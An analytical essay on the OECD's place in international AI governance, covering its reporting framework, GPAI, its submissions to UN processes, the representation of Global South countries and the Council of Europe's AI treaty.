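A group of AI companies made separate commitments at Seoul to define thresholds at which the risks from their models would become intolerable. The OECD opened a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI that summer. In the first Hiroshima reports, developers of highly capable models described capability levels that trigger additional safeguards. The reports make it easier to see that developers use thresholds, but they do not establish a common one, and a company could set its own too high.

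The closing statement of the February 2025 Paris summit listed the OECD's work and the Hiroshima Process among existing international initiatives, alongside those of the UN, the Council of Europe and others. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The OECD and the French government launched the reporting framework three days before the leaders' meeting began. The launch publicized the framework, but its mandate came from the G7, and signing the Paris statement did not oblige a country to promote the framework.

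In New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI held a ministerial meeting at the AI summit and events on transparency, open-source tools and AI in agriculture. According to the OECD, GPAI also planned to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, one of the summit's products. At the same time, the OECD was seeking more open-source tools for its catalogue.

A month before the New Delhi summit, Shatakratu Sahu of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, had told the Brookings audience that attending would not be enough. Sahu had followed Indian AI policy for two years and had not seen the reporting framework treated as the preferred voluntary scheme. Sahu advised the OECD to work with India's AI Safety Institute and with the regulators for sectors such as finance and health. By late November 2026, Infosys was still the only Indian organisation on the OECD's list.

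## How does the OECD relate to the United Nations and the Council of Europe?

In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The OECD had adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the Rathenau Instituut asked Perset how the two texts would fit together. She answered that "different organisations have different mandates and different strengths" but should all work towards the same ends, above all human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. She said that UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the European Commission took part in the OECD's work, and that the OECD took part in theirs.

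Perset did not say which organisation was responsible for which tasks, and for those two texts it hardly mattered. UNESCO adopted its recommendation that November. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), 193 countries signed it, but it is no more legally binding than the OECD's. A government can therefore adopt both without a court having to decide which takes precedence. The division of labour became more pressing in October 2023, when the UN Secretary-General formed an advisory body to propose how the world should govern AI.

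### The OECD's offer to the UN

In its interim report, the UN advisory body listed 15 functions that international institutions might perform, from reviewing national policies to verifying compliance with international law. It asked for comments by the end of March 2024, and the OECD (2024) replied function by function. The OECD's working party on AI governance, where government delegates sit, prepared the reply with the Secretariat and considered it at two meetings, but the OECD's page for the document carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' alone.

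The reply credits the UN with "undisputed expertise" in capacity building (helping countries acquire skills and institutions), AI for social benefit and human rights law. It describes the OECD primarily as a forum that works with business, for expert analysis and sharing good practice.

The working party's detailed comments make this division less clear. On capacity building, which it had just credited to the UN, the working party listed a toolkit written with the Inter-American Development Bank, reviews of Germany and Egypt, and a dialogue with the African Union. Access to the benefits of AI was the only function that it said seemed to suit the UN's mandate. For most of the others, it named something the OECD was already doing.

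| Function in the UN's interim report | What the OECD said it had | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Review AI policies every six months | A database covering 70 jurisdictions | Extend it to other UN members, possibly under joint branding |
| Scan for risks that cross borders | An expert group on AI futures, created in 2023 | A place in the group for the UN Secretariat |
| Classify AI models by risk | A 2022 framework for classifying AI systems | Joint workshops |
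| Build a shared vocabulary | Its definition of an AI system and a network of experts | Wider participation in the network, with the UN's help |
| Align norms | The AI Principles and a catalogue of tools | A larger catalogue, in partnership with the UN |
| Enforce rules and share information | National contact points for complaints about companies, and a monitor of AI incidents | A joint second version of the monitor |

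The claimed match was close for the policy database, because the OECD already surveyed governments every six months, although it published its review only once a year. The match on risk was much looser. The advisory body wanted to grade existing and upcoming models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. The OECD's framework describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task, and assigns no grade. An example from the working party suggests why a single grade would be hard to assign. Facial recognition makes a smartphone more secure but can threaten people's liberties when used elsewhere.

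Most of the offers would have brought the UN into something the OECD already ran. Governments would not have had to answer two surveys, but the OECD would have remained in charge of the design. The proposal to share the database came closest to an equal partnership.

### Binding rules

The advisory body also raised the possibility of negotiating binding frameworks or treaties. The working party neither supported nor opposed the idea. It listed rules that already existed or were nearly finished, including the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, and said a key goal would be to align international instruments "as much as possible". On this point, it offered only to help include the right people in the discussions, partly through its network of experts.

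The OECD's suggestions on enforcement were also mild. Its guidelines for multinational enterprises, which cover the development and use of technology, provide for settling disputes out of court through contact points in 50 countries. The working party suggested training these offices to handle AI cases. It pointed to standards and certification for checking whether AI systems comply with international law. None of this would let an international body order a company to withdraw a dangerous system. The caution is understandable because the reply came from a committee whose governments had not agreed to seek a global treaty.

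### What the advisory body recommended

In September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* proposed new UN institutions, including an independent scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The OECD had invited the UN to join its groups, but the report instead named the OECD and GPAI as research partners for the new scientific panel.

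The proposals overlapped with the OECD's work most clearly on definitions and incidents. The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions, because standards bodies had not agreed on the meaning of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Governments would use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. At the time, the OECD was developing its common format for incident reports.

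The UN AI Advisory Body wanted to work through the UN mainly because of representation. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. It also criticized the UN, where many agencies dealt with some aspect of AI but none covered it comprehensively. Its goal for international AI governance was close to Perset's. It wanted a "coherent, interoperable whole" and feared that governments would otherwise compete by weakening their rules.

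In New York on 22 September, Amandeep Singh Gill and Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, announced closer co-operation between the UN and the OECD, according to the United Nations' *UN and OECD announce next steps in collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The OECD (2024) said the collaboration would focus on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. The announcement did not include a timetable, budget or joint body.

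According to the OECD's page on its input to UN processes, the UN's new scientific panel later cited the OECD's incident monitor, policy observatory and AI index, as well as GPAI, in its preliminary report of July 2026. The page also lists the two OECD submissions, but no joint assessment. The citations show that the panel found OECD data useful, but this falls short of the promised collaboration.

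### "Avoiding duplication"

Perset's division made the second submission on 30 April 2026, while the UN was preparing the first Global Dialogue. Her name is not on it, so it is evidence of the division's position rather than a statement by her.

The division offered fewer joint projects than in 2024 and mostly described OECD tools the Dialogue could use. It wanted participants to agree on how the Dialogue "complements and connects with existing international efforts", and it warned against duplication three times. The OECD saw the Dialogue's value in bringing existing discussions to a wider audience and helping more policymakers use existing definitions, data and frameworks.

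This makes practical sense, because a ministry with two people working on AI would gain nothing from reporting the same failure to the OECD and the UN in different formats. But many of the "existing efforts" are the OECD's own, so the division was also defending its work against a possible competitor. A country that first joins the discussion at the Dialogue would find many of the terms already settled.

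The outcome in Geneva was close to what the division had asked for. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House thought this could help countries agree on technical terms and basic safety measures, but could not bind the United States or China. It also warned that a badly handled process could cause more fragmentation.

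Yoichi Iida told the same United Nations session on interoperability that the OECD's AI Principles could be one foundation for it, and that Japan had based its domestic guidelines and national AI law on them. However, Japan is an OECD member and helped write the Principles, so its experience is weak evidence of whether they suit a country that had no part in writing them.

### 118 countries

The most serious objection to the OECD's role is that a group of mostly rich states has been setting terms for everyone else. The session's Costa Rican co-chair, whose own country belongs to the OECD, said that 118 countries, mainly from the global South, "are not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance.

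Perset told the United Nations session that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, while those in China produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test and whom others trust to certify that a system is safe. She wanted every country to have the capacity to help define shared terms and tests, as well as a seat at meetings.

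Gill said that fragmentation may force states with less capacity to choose between adopting dominant frameworks that do not fit local conditions and losing access to data, trade and investment. Interoperability on the OECD's terms could leave them with much the same choice, which strengthens the objection.

This could happen unintentionally with the OECD's incident monitor, which collects incidents from the world's news media. Suppose an automated benefits system wrongly rejects people who apply in a Creole language, and no journalist reports it. The failure would not enter the monitor, and a regulator elsewhere who relied on the monitor would have no warning about the same software.

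The figure of 118 is identical to the advisory body's 2024 count and probably comes from it. That count left out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, so it measured participation only in selected initiatives outside the UN. "Not meaningfully engaged" is a broader claim. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in its post *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting. Still, attending a two-day meeting is not the same as drafting a standard, and the narrower finding is damaging even without the broader claim.

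### Does GPAI answer the objection?

The OECD's best institutional reply is GPAI, where countries from outside the OECD have an equal say. At the time of the merger, the OECD said GPAI was meant to welcome developing and emerging economies. But its two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are not poor, and only eight of its countries are outside the OECD. Even if all eight were among the 118, the other 110 would still be left out.

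GPAI's events reach more countries than its membership does. More than 170 people from 41 countries attended a workshop in Tokyo in May 2025, and 12% of them came from Africa, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. Perset joined the closing panel on GPAI's future, alongside a Ghanaian minister and an official from the Council of Europe. One group discussed the use of AI in the global South and proposed "living labs", where countries could share data and examples of what works. The organisers took the proposals to GPAI's plenary the next month. Non-members could therefore propose ideas, but the members control the work programme.

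The OECD has also been preparing an AI Policy Toolkit with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. At workshops, officials and others described what makes AI policy difficult in their countries and what help they need. The toolkit, still unfinished in April 2026, is meant partly to let governments gauge how closely they follow the OECD AI Principles. Participants can therefore shape the advice on applying the Principles, but not the Principles themselves.

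Perset's division acknowledged in its submission that many countries are underrepresented. It emphasised their lack of capacity, and recommended development aid and help with statistics. Both would be useful, but a non-member country with good statistics and trained officials would still have no vote on the OECD Council. The toolkit and GPAI are therefore a good answer to the criticism that the OECD ignores poorer countries, but a weaker one to the criticism that it makes decisions for them.

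A better defence is that a small group can agree sooner, and other countries can then adopt what they find useful. Any government can copy the OECD's definition of an AI system at no cost and without permission. This defence fails when governments start to recognise one another's safety tests, because any other country then needs the consent of the governments already taking part.

### A global framework within a year

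On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). This built on his message in Geneva in July. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the United Nations session with Costa Rica, said he had stressed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify them.

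Both Guterres and Perset's division want countries to co-operate more closely, but Guterres is asking for considerably more than the division, which wanted the UN to extend the reach of existing frameworks. The OECD could contribute its definitions and incident format to a global framework, but it has no ready-made system of independent oversight. Its staff check companies' reports under the Hiroshima Process for completeness but not for accuracy.

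One year is also very short, given that the UN advisory body's interim report put verification among the functions that would take more than three years to set up. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway to Guterres's deadline. Governments could plausibly agree on shared terms by then, since much of the drafting is done. Independent oversight would require them to decide who may inspect an AI developer and what happens if the developer refuses.

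### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has already produced a binding treaty, the Framework Convention, and according to the OECD, its drafters used the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. The OECD has an interest in saying so, but the wording of the two definitions is indeed close. The Council of Europe therefore did not have to negotiate a definition from scratch, and a government that joins the treaty can use largely the same terms in its work with the OECD. The definitions could still diverge, because the treaty will not change if the OECD Council revises its definition again.

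Perset made her remark about working with the Council of Europe in 2021, three years before the treaty opened for signature, so it doesn't show what she thinks of the treaty. The OECD and the Council of Europe still work together. Members of parliament from OECD countries outside the Council of Europe join an enlarged session of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). On 2 October 2026 this enlarged assembly adopted a resolution on the OECD's role in evaluating how AI affects work, according to the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

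Unlike the AI Principles, the treaty will be legally binding once in force, but only on those that have ratified it. Signing usually only signals that a government intends to ratify. The OECD described the treaty as "binding upon signatories" in its 2024 submission, which is not quite right.

Governments that ratify the Council of Europe treaty must address the risks from private use of AI, but they can either apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take other suitable measures. According to declarations attached to the treaty, Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. A private bank that uses AI to assess loans might therefore face different rules in the two countries, even if both ratified the treaty. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so ratification probably adds little for companies that already comply with the Act.

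Twenty countries and the EU had signed the treaty by the time the Council of Europe announced Albania's signature in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The only party to have ratified it is the EU, which did so on 15 May at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature, because none of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately.

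The treaty does little for representation either, and no African country has signed it. Fifteen of the 20 countries that have signed are European members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Twelve of the 20 are outside the OECD, but most of these are small European states.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. In June 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) urged governments to sign. By late November the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) had recorded no activity on the AI treaty that month.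 The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.
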